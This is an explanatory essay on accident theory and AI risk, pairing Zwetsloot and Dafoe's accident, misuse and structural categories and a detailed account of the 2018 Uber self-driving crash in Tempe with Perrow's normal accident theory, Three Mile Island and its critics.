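# System accidents and organizational failure: between accident and structural risk in AI

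## The three categories of AI risk and the 2018 Uber crash

Accident research is the study of how complex technology harms people and what could have prevented the harm. Investigators have traditionally looked for a broken part or an operator's mistake. From the 1980s onwards, a number of sociologists and engineers argued that some disasters cannot be traced to either. In the best-known version of this argument, the sociologist Charles Perrow held that certain technologies are so complex, and leave so little slack, that small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody anticipated. Other researchers emphasized how organizations use information and respond to warnings. Much of the evidence came from nuclear power, spaceflight and the handling of nuclear weapons.

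The same dispute arises over artificial intelligence (AI). When a company puts an AI system in a car or gives it access to a computer network, and the system causes harm that nobody wanted, people disagree about what kind of event it was. Some call it a fault, meaning a defect in a part, a design or one person's action that is enough to explain the harm. Others call it an organizational failure and trace the harm to how an organization divides work, passes on information, sets priorities or handles warnings. Still others trace it to the incentives and rules under which a whole industry operates. The explanation matters because a company can repair a fault by itself, while fixing bad incentives across an industry usually requires law or agreement among competitors.

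### Accident, misuse and structure

Much of the writing on AI risk in the late 2010s sorted harms into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these two categories left out a good deal. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

They defined accident risk as the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended. Their main example was a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and hits something. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use a system unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking a video for political disruption or turning a drone with target recognition into a guided bomb. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from people's incentives and environment,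 or from the way a technology changes either one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. As a result, governments write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous tools and punish culpable individuals, but neglect earlier causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this gap with the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, and so helped to bring on a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. On that reading, the railways contributed to the war without malfunctioning or being misused. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe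 acknowledged.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separated structural risk from misuse and accident risk by asking whether changing the behaviour of one person or one system would have greatly reduced the risk, which can be called the single-agent test. People who think in terms of misuse imagine changing the motives, incentives or access of one malicious individual, and people who think in terms of accidents imagine a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. The structural view assumes that in many situations neither change would affect the level of risk much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

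The test is about the level of risk, not the particular harm. Someone can cause an avalanche, in the sense that the snow would not have slid that afternoon without them, even though the danger on that slope hardly depends on them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe then divided the structural view into two questions. The first is how AI affects structure, which covers cases in which the technology puts pressure on well-meaning decision-makers. If AI made it easier to track missile submarines, for example, a state might fear for its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and might escalate early in a crisis. AI could raise the risk of war in this way even if no AI system failed or took part in the fighting. The second question is how structure affects AI, through the pressures on the people who build and deploy these systems. Under this question, Zwetsloot and Dafoe classed as structural some risks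 that at first look like plain accidents or misuse.

The three categories of AI risk overlap. A collision caused by a self-driving car misreading its surroundings is a typical accident risk, but it can also be a structural risk if competition or career pressure led the engineers to take chances. The 2018 Uber crash is the example given of this overlap.

### What happened in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The Advanced Technologies Group, the self-driving unit of the ride-hailing company Uber, owned the car and had fitted it with experimental software. One employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019),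 by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and by law does not assign fault or blame.

Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
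|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
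| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | (none recorded) | Operator takes the wheel |

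The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software's design kept it from correctly predicting her path. The software forecast an object's path from its type and recent positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object, which it usually assumed was stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not designed it to account for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might intend to cross, though it could sometimes infer a crossing from steady tracking. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers on their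 drives.

The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design delayed braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back all braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to act. It did not warn her when this pause began. If the hazard remained after the pause, the car would brake up to its permitted limits only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake hard unnecessarily.

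Safety therefore depended entirely on the operator, who was watching television on her phone. Records from the streaming service showed that a programme played throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the car's moving time looking down at the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final look down began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and ended about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet display, but the tablet's data did not support this. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, enough to prevent the crash.

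### The disabled brake

Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a different account. They wrote that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had purposely turned the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed this decision to pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The final findings, published nine months later, differ from this account in important ways.

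The car had two emergency braking systems. Volvo's factory-installed system switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo both said this was for compatibility, because the two sets of radars worked on the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. The other system was Uber's own. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018) stated, based on Uber's account, that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour. The final investigation showed that Uber's system was available within limits, after the one-second pause. Early press coverage confused the two systems. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), for instance, linked the concern about erratic behaviour to the Volvo brakes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "emergency brake" could also refer to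 either system.

The distinction matters to their argument because the two brakes would have performed very differently. Volvo simulated its own system in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that it would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, though an independent British test on a closed course gave results in the same direction. Uber's brake would have done much less, because the software recognized the emergency so late. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking that began 1.2 seconds before impact and built up no faster than Uber's limit allowed would have taken only about 8 mph off the car's speed. Full braking with no limits might or might not have stopped the car in time. It needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph and had about 22 metres left, which allowed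 almost no distance for the brakes to engage.

The claim that the car could have stopped in time is well supported for Volvo's brake but marginal for Uber's. The motive that Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave, however, applies to Uber's brake. Volvo's was off because of an engineering problem, which Uber solved after the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on which system should have priority.

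Some support for the motive comes from a November 2018 Business Insider investigation, which drew on internal documents and seven current and former employees. It contains the phrase "dangerous trade-offs with safety", which Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted. Employees said leaders were anxious to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth demonstration ride because they feared he would close the unit. In November 2017 a product document called for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later engineers announced by email that they were suppressing emergency manoeuvres.

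The timing suggests a commercial motive, but the email gave safety as the reason, because a car that brakes or swerves violently can cause a crash if the operator and surrounding drivers are not alert. One employee remarked that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, which is a weaker claim than saying the engineers acted for appearances. The NTSB's final report does not discuss the demonstration ride, the chief executive's plans or pressure from rivals. The commercial motive is plausible and partly documented, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed insiders, some of whom blamed poor communication instead.

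### One crash, three descriptions

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed two further factors, which were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

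The crash can be described as a fault by citing only the probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road. Uber forbade phones at the wheel, the operator had completed her training and had driven the route 73 times, and the NTSB found that she could probably have prevented the death by paying attention. Another investigator might blame the software. Uber later simulated the crash with its revised code of September 2018, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Either defect is enough to explain the death, though neither was a breakdown. The car recorded no sensor or system failure on that trip, and the software did what its designers had specified.

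The organizational failure began months before the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator because it believed a new tablet had made logging easy. The change removed the colleague most likely to notice an operator using a phone. It also let the company put more cars on the road, and Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that Uber could log twice as many miles with the same pair of drivers. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. They still found that 18 operators had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The unit had over a thousand employees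 but no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety management.

According to Business Insider, a lead safety driver also emailed a complaint to the head of the unit a couple of days before the crash, and the move to single operators was among the main grievances. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, likewise reported that a manager in the division had raised concerns days before the crash. Khosrowshahi later told staff that "we have screwed up" (Business Insider, *'We have screwed up'*).

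The structural description also covers the conditions under which Uber made these choices. Arizona required no application from a company that wanted to test automated cars with a person on board. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but submission was voluntary and the agency did not evaluate what it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The conditions also included commercial pressure, because Uber was behind its rivals and the industry measured progress by miles driven without human help. Uber's own safety report later linked that measure to "perverse incentives". After the crash, Arizona suspended Uber but did not change its rules for such tests, so any other developer could still test a car at 45 mph with a single operator and no outside review.

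This last description is the hardest to establish. The gaps in regulation are documented, but a gap can allow a bad decision without causing it. To show that structure caused Uber's practices, one would want to compare Uber with other developers under the same rules and similar competition, and see whether they drifted into the same practices. Neither the NTSB nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe made that comparison. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also counted career pressure inside Uber as structural, along with market pressure, so their scheme has no separate category for organizational failure.

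The single-agent test does not settle the matter either. Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had put her phone away, which seems to point to a fault. But the test concerns the level of risk, and a more conscientious operator that Sunday would have done little to reduce the risk that an Uber test car would eventually kill someone. Uber had already caught 18 other operators with their phones, after checks that it admitted were infrequent, and the research that the NTSB reviewed consistently found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures. Changing Uber would have reduced the risk a great deal. This supports calling the risk structural if only individuals count as agents, but counts against it if a company is also an agent.

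Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, objected to the word "accident" in a statement attached to the final report. He wrote that accidents are unforeseeable, whereas this sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". He held that nearly every link in the sequence had played a part, from the operator's phone and Herzberg's crossing to the missing second operator and the absence of federal rules. The evidence gives little reason to disagree. But a regulator, court or researcher who has to classify the crash needs a reason to put one cause ahead of the others, even if the operator's lapse, Uber's management and the state's inaction are all accurate explanations of the same death.

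## System accidents, interactive complexity and tight coupling

Each description of the Tempe crash is based on a factor that people could have identified and changed beforehand, such as the operator's phone use, the one-second hold on braking or the decision to drop the second operator. Perrow argued that for some accidents nobody, however competent and careful, could have listed such factors in advance. He developed the idea after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), reissued in 1999 with a long afterword.

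### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow started from the observation that nothing people build is perfect. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry, lists six things that can fail in any system: its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Engineers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms. Most accidents that still happen are component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail in a sequence the designers could anticipate. If a dam gives way, engineers understand what will follow, even if they cannot stop it.

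A system accident comes from several failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. Perrow opened *Normal Accidents* with an everyday example. Someone with a job interview finds the coffee pot cracked, makes coffee another way, leaves late and locks the keys inside. The spare key is on loan to a friend, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and a bus strike has filled all the taxis. How We Learn Reading Room's *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a blog post of extracts from the later edition, includes his conclusion that each failure was trivial and had a backup, and that their interaction explains the accident.

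Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, distinguishes system accidents from component failure accidents only by whether the system's designers had anticipated the interaction. Severity is not a factor, so a component failure accident can kill thousands of people and a system accident can injure no one.

Perrow also called system accidents "normal accidents". The word "normal" misleads many readers, because he used it to mean inherent in the system. He insisted that it was "not a statement of frequency" and gave the example of death, which is normal but happens to each person only once.

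### What makes a system complex or tightly coupled

Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to such accidents. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Perrow contrasted these complex interactions with linear ones, which people expect or can at least foresee. For example, a crane operator who swings a heavy load over a boiler knows what will happen if the cable snaps, even though a falling load is not part of normal production.

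His example of a complex interaction was the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The charts showed the wrong position and depth for the wreck. The gash happened to lie where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and flowed to a seal around a shaft that ran through to the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas and caught fire. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. No one had intended the cargo and the engine room to be connected, and the crew could not have known that the slight jolt had connected them.

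A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can diagnose and stop it. Perrow listed the features that tend to accompany interactive complexity and tight coupling.

| Feature | More complex | More linear |
|---|---|---|
| Position of parts | Close together | Far apart |
| Shared connections | One part serves several others, so one event can disable them all | Each connection has one use |
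| Subsystems | Interconnected | Separate |
| Substitutes | Limited | Easy to find |
| Feedback loops | Many | Few |
| Controls | Multiple and interacting | Separate, with one purpose each |
| Information about the system's state | Indirect | Direct |
| Understanding of the process | Limited | Extensive |

| Feature | More tightly coupled | More loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Impossible | Possible |
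| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Ways to reach the goal | One | Several |
| Spare supplies, equipment and staff | Few | Available |
| Buffers and backups | Only those that designers built in | Others turn up by luck |
| Substitutes | Only those that designers planned | Others turn up by luck |

Interactive complexity and tight coupling are matters of degree. Perrow stressed that even the most complex systems have only a few complex interactions, and the rest are linear. Complexity is also distinct from advanced technology. He classed fighter plane manufacturing as linear, because each step follows from the last, and universities as complex, because teaching, research and administration affect each other in unplanned ways.

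He then combined the two properties in a chart. The table gives some of his placements.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, mining, welfare agencies |

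A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a breach or delay the water, but its failures are easy to understand. An assembly line is linear and has slack, so a stoppage in the middle does not affect the far end in unexpected ways. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can replace an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. Only complex, tightly coupled systems, such as nuclear plants, have small failures that combine unexpectedly and then spread too fast to contain.

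Companies accept interactive complexity and tight coupling because they are profitable. A chemical plant saves fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, which links two stages that could have run independently. Perrow reported that Canada's CANDU reactors were said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The American industry took its design from the nuclear navy and, for economy, scaled it up to a size he considered unsafe.

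### Three Mile Island

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed the accident minute by minute, and Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reproduces its account. The plant had two water circuits. One carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators. In the other, feedwater absorbed that heat and turned to steam, which drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer kept the water in the first circuit under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and a relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

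Early on 28 March 1979, a crew was clearing a blockage in a feedwater purifier. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that control its valves, as it had at least twice before. The valves closed, and at 36 seconds past four the feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later. With no feedwater to carry away its heat, the reactor's water expanded, the relief valve opened to release the pressure, and eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut itself down. The turbine, relief valve and reactor had all responded normally. But the radioactive material in the core kept producing about 6 per cent as much heat as in full operation, which the plant still had to remove.

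Several things then went wrong without the operators noticing. One operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but not that a closed valve on each of their two lines was blocking the water. Workers had closed both valves for a test two days earlier, and the Commission never established whether they had reopened them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have alerted the operator, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

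The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went off when the power that opened the valve went off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Reactor water poured out through it for two hours and 22 minutes. The operators also had no direct way to measure the water around the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, designers had seen no need for a water-level gauge because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators therefore relied on the water level in the pressurizer.

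That level was rising, although the reactor was losing water. At first the pumps were adding more water than the valve let out. Then the falling pressure allowed the water around the core to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure. When two emergency pumps began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute, an operator concluded that there was too much water. Within a few minutes he turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

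Another clue was the hot pipe below the relief valve, but that pipe was usually hot because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time. The shift supervisor put the higher reading down to leftover heat. More than a hundred alarms had sounded within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Eight minutes in, someone noticed the closed feedwater valves, and an operator opened them. Shortly after five o'clock the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and turned them off, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

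Someone closed a backup valve below the relief valve at 6:22. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and one operator testified that the crew could not think of anything else to try. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water. More than half of the core melted, by Perrow's account, but the containment building held. The NRC estimates that people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, compared with about six from a chest X-ray.

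Perrow counted four failures: the fault in the feedwater system, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three had happened before, and he argued that operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The Commission, however, concluded that the closed emergency valves, which cut off emergency feedwater for eight minutes, had no significant effect on the outcome except to distract the operators. The physical damage came from the open relief valve, the misread instruments and the decision to cut back the injection pumps. The misreading still supports Perrow's main point about visibility, because the instruments worked mostly as their designers intended and competent people drew the wrong conclusion from them.

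Perrow's claim that the accident was "not a preventable one" is weaker, because *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) itself describes several warnings. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had written a long memo that predicted almost exactly this sequence. The NRC had it by November 1977. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, received it the following April and took nine months to reply that it had already considered the matter.

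In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the injection pumps. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent capacity, and the operators found the valve in time. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an article on the nuclear-power blog Atomic Insights, describes the first twenty minutes at the two plants as virtually identical, until one Davis-Besse operator worked out what was happening. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated proposed warning every plant with the same equipment, but the proposal stalled in the customer service department. When a colleague eventually asked about it at a water cooler, the manager replied that there was no problem, and the colleague was left unsure which problem he meant.

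Some engineers had anticipated the interaction, though the plant's operators had not. Perrow replied that warnings look obvious only afterwards. The NRC was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year from utilities, more than it could analyse. Even a well-placed warning would have helped the operators only if they had recognized the kind of accident they were facing. By contrast, the President's Commission's *Overall Conclusion* called for fundamental changes in the organization, procedures and practices of the NRC and the industry and, "above all", in their attitudes. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations by the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had considered most of them unimportant. On this evidence, Three Mile Island shows how small failures can conceal each other,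 but it is a poor example of an accident that no organization could have prevented.

### The argument for inevitability

Perrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its safeguards and its operators.
2. In a system with high interactive complexity, some combinations of failures will interact in ways nobody has anticipated. There are too many combinations to examine, so designers cannot remove all the dangerous ones.
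3. In a tightly coupled system, the resulting disturbance spreads before operators can diagnose it and improvise a remedy.
4. Unexpected interactions call for decentralized control, because only the people closest to the process can make sense of them. Tight coupling calls for centralized control, because the response must be immediate and coordinated. No organization can have both.
5. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a system accident sooner or later, however well people run it.

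The first premise is hard to dispute, and it is necessary to the argument because complexity and coupling do not cause anything by themselves. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary from a computer science group in Bielefeld, corrects Perrow's wording on this point, arguing that the two properties are states and that an accident needs an event to set it off.

Perrow's argument depends mostly on the second premise, which simple arithmetic supports. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, notes that standard risk analysis takes one component at a time, whereas the possible combinations of three or four failures vastly outnumber the components. Perrow added that safeguards contribute to the problem, because every backup is another part that can interact with the rest. He cited an early Ranger moon probe that arrived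 with its power supply run down because of a short circuit in a safety device.

Even so, the premise applies to a system as it is at a given moment. Designers learn, and Perrow accepted that most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear or gained slack. Air traffic control, for instance, became less tightly coupled as the rules for separating aircraft improved. He allowed that engineers might one day do the same for nuclear plants.

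Three Mile Island only partly supports the third premise. The operators had more than two hours to close the backup valve, and the Commission judged that the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience if they had recognized the leak and closed the valve, or had left the injection pumps running. Misunderstanding, rather than lack of time, kept them from stopping the accident. Tight coupling still mattered, because the crew could not switch off the remaining heat in the core while they worked out what was wrong.

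The fourth premise is the most contested. Perrow wrote in the 1999 edition that, after much discussion, "we could not find a way to have both", but in the encyclopedia entry he called the combination only "difficult, and perhaps impossible". Researchers who study high reliability organizations reply that some organizations manage both. Without this premise, the argument still shows that some system accidents will occur, but it leaves open whether good management could make them very rare.

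Perrow expected training, quality control and better design to make system accidents less frequent, but he did not think they would be enough. People often report his conclusion in a stronger form. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work in patient safety, describes a major accident as becoming more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety".

### A worked example

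To illustrate the second premise, suppose a plant has 1,000 parts. Each part is degraded 1 per cent of the time, meaning that it is worn, miscalibrated or wrongly set but not obviously broken. The parts form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 is dangerous when both its parts are degraded at once, the plant has about 50 dangerous pairs, and nobody knows which they are.

If parts degrade independently, the chance that both members of a given pair are degraded at the same moment is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If each week is a fresh draw, the expected number of dangerous coincidences in a year is:

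52 × 499,500 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.26

This is about one every four years. The table shows what happens when the designers change the parts.

| Plant | Parts | Time each part is degraded | Dangerous coincidences per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1% | 0.26 | 4 years |
| Better parts | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.065 | 15 years |
| Much better parts | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0026 | 385 years |
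| 100 extra backup parts | 1,100 | 1% | 0.31 | 3 years |
| Twice as many parts | 2,000 | 1% | 1.04 | 1 year |
| Twice as many parts, each better | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.26 | 4 years |

Halving the time that parts spend degraded cuts the rate of coincidences to a quarter, because both members of a pair have to be degraded. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs and therefore the rate, so a company that doubles the size of its plant has to halve the time each part spends degraded to keep the rate about the same. Backups help if they prevent more coincidences than they create, but the calculation counts only those they create, which here add a fifth to the total.

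Designers could also look for the dangerous pairs of parts directly. At one hour per pair, checking all of them would take one engineer about 250 years, which is expensive but possible for a large team. Checking every combination of three parts would take about 83,000 years. Engineers would rule out most combinations quickly, but to do that they must know which parts cannot affect each other, and the *Dauntless Colocotronis* accident shows how engineers can be wrong about this.

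Coupling affects how many coincidences lead to accidents. If the plant has enough slack for operators to catch nine coincidences in ten, the original rate falls to 0.026 a year, or one accident in 38 years. If it has no slack, every coincidence leads to an accident.

The absolute figures mean little. A fresh draw every day would give 1.8 coincidences a year, seven times as many. Real failures are also often not independent, since a flood, a power cut or a careless contractor can degrade many parts at once. Above all, nobody can measure the proportion of dangerous pairs, because it describes interactions that people have not yet noticed. Still, the comparison between plants holds as long as these assumptions are the same for each plant.

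### How well the theory stands up

The same table shows a problem with the word "inevitable". A plant that averages 0.26 dangerous coincidences a year and one that averages 0.0026 would both have one eventually if they kept running. But over a 40-year life, the first can expect about ten, while the second has roughly a 10 per cent chance of having any. A government might reasonably close the first and keep the second. The premises do not show which of the two a real nuclear plant is closer to.

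In 1981 Perrow wrote that at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents had preceded Three Mile Island, and he predicted about sixteen more in the next five years. He set no threshold for a near accident, so the forecast is almost impossible to check. The NRC still calls Three Mile Island the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but this doesn't refute him, because he did not predict sixteen meltdowns.

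Another objection is that the theory's concepts are too poorly defined to settle which accidents it covers. This is one of five criticisms made by the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (*The limits of normal accident theory*, 1999). Perrow's own chart supports it. He put marine transport among the linear systems, although his main illustration of a complex interaction is a tanker. He put mining among the complex systems, but the encyclopedia entry describes it as linear. He listed features without a rule for weighing them, so two careful people could place the same system in different cells.

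A system's place on Perrow's chart can also change. SINTEF's researchers applied his theory to a gas blowout on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform. The planners had regarded the operation as not especially complex, but once the crew lost control of the well, they could not see what was happening in it. They needed the main power supply to pump in heavy drilling mud but had shut it down for fear of igniting the gas, and the same danger kept a supply ship from bringing more mud. The researchers suggested that complexity and coupling are more changeable than Perrow implied. If so, a classification made beforehand can be wrong during an emergency.

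Perrow answered this objection by citing Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who found a way to measure complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants. He said their results supported the theory. Their work shows that measurement is possible in at least one industry. But the largest and most complex refineries in their sample were also the oldest, so it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from the effects of size and age.

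The computer date problem of 2000 was a rough test of how tightly coupled the wider world was. Many people feared that failures in old software would trigger one another worldwide. Quite a few systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow attributed this partly to years of repair work, but also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He came to see the theory as suited to single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, which may be loosely connected to others.

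Hopkins's most damaging criticism is that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow largely agreed. The most famous industrial disasters between his book and his encyclopedia entry were the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the explosion at Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He did not regard any of them as a true system accident. He wrote that designers, management and workers had made large mistakes in every case, and that all four disasters were "clearly avoidable". He put the number of deaths at Bhopal alone at between 4,000 and 10,000.

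Perrow always said that system accidents were uncommon, so their rarity is consistent with his theory, but it limits the theory's usefulness. If nearly all disasters have ordinary causes, a government that wants fewer disasters should mostly focus on those causes. Hopkins went too far, though, in concluding that the theory has very limited relevance to policy. Perrow recommended loosening the coupling of dangerous systems and moving them away from people, which also reduces the harm from ordinary failures. The Vaiont dam disaster in Italy struck without warning and killed 3,000 people by Perrow's count, while the Teton dam failure in Idaho killed only a few because people had a few hours' notice.

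### Power and production pressure

Perrow's concept of the system accident did not explain preventable disasters, which he attributed to power. In a pure system accident, he wrote, nobody is under production pressure or does anything seriously wrong. Most real accidents are different, because owners and managers benefit from running a plant faster or more cheaply while other people bear much of the risk.

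Production pressure can make small failures more common. In the invented plant, if managers postponed maintenance and each part was degraded 2 per cent of the time instead of 1, dangerous coincidences would quadruple. Pressure can also use up slack. The captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* had to catch a high tide in Wales or wait five days for another. To save about six hours, he took a short cut through the Scilly Isles at full speed. Fishing boats delayed his last turn, the helm was still on automatic when he ordered it, and the ship ran aground and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow argued that the pressure had made the voyage more complex and more tightly coupled.

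He called a related mechanism the "socialization of risk", in which a company passes the cost of accidents to the public. One large reinsurer found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by avoiding claims. It reduced its staff of property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to accept riskier buildings. More buildings burned, but the currency gains more than covered the losses.

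In the 1999 afterword, Perrow made power even more central. He explained the *Challenger* launch as managers overruling their engineers, and rejected the view that people in a shared culture had gradually come to accept the danger. He also adopted two ideas from the political scientist Scott Sagan, that organizations work with limited information and shifting goals and that groups within them pursue their own interests at the expense of safety. Hopkins objected that such additions replace the theory instead of expanding it. The objection is fair for Bhopal and *Challenger*, where power explains the accidents and the chart adds little. It is less convincing where pressure causes harm through complexity and coupling, as on the *Torrey Canyon*.

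Perrow thought that power also shapes what people call an accident afterwards. In 1981 he wrote that owners prefer to call an accident "unique", as with a freak earthquake, because then nobody is liable. Failing that, they call it "discrete", meaning a single fault that they can repair. They avoid any suggestion that they had calculated the risk or that the system itself was to blame. Two months after Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox called it a discrete accident, in which one valve had failed and the operators had not followed the correct procedures.

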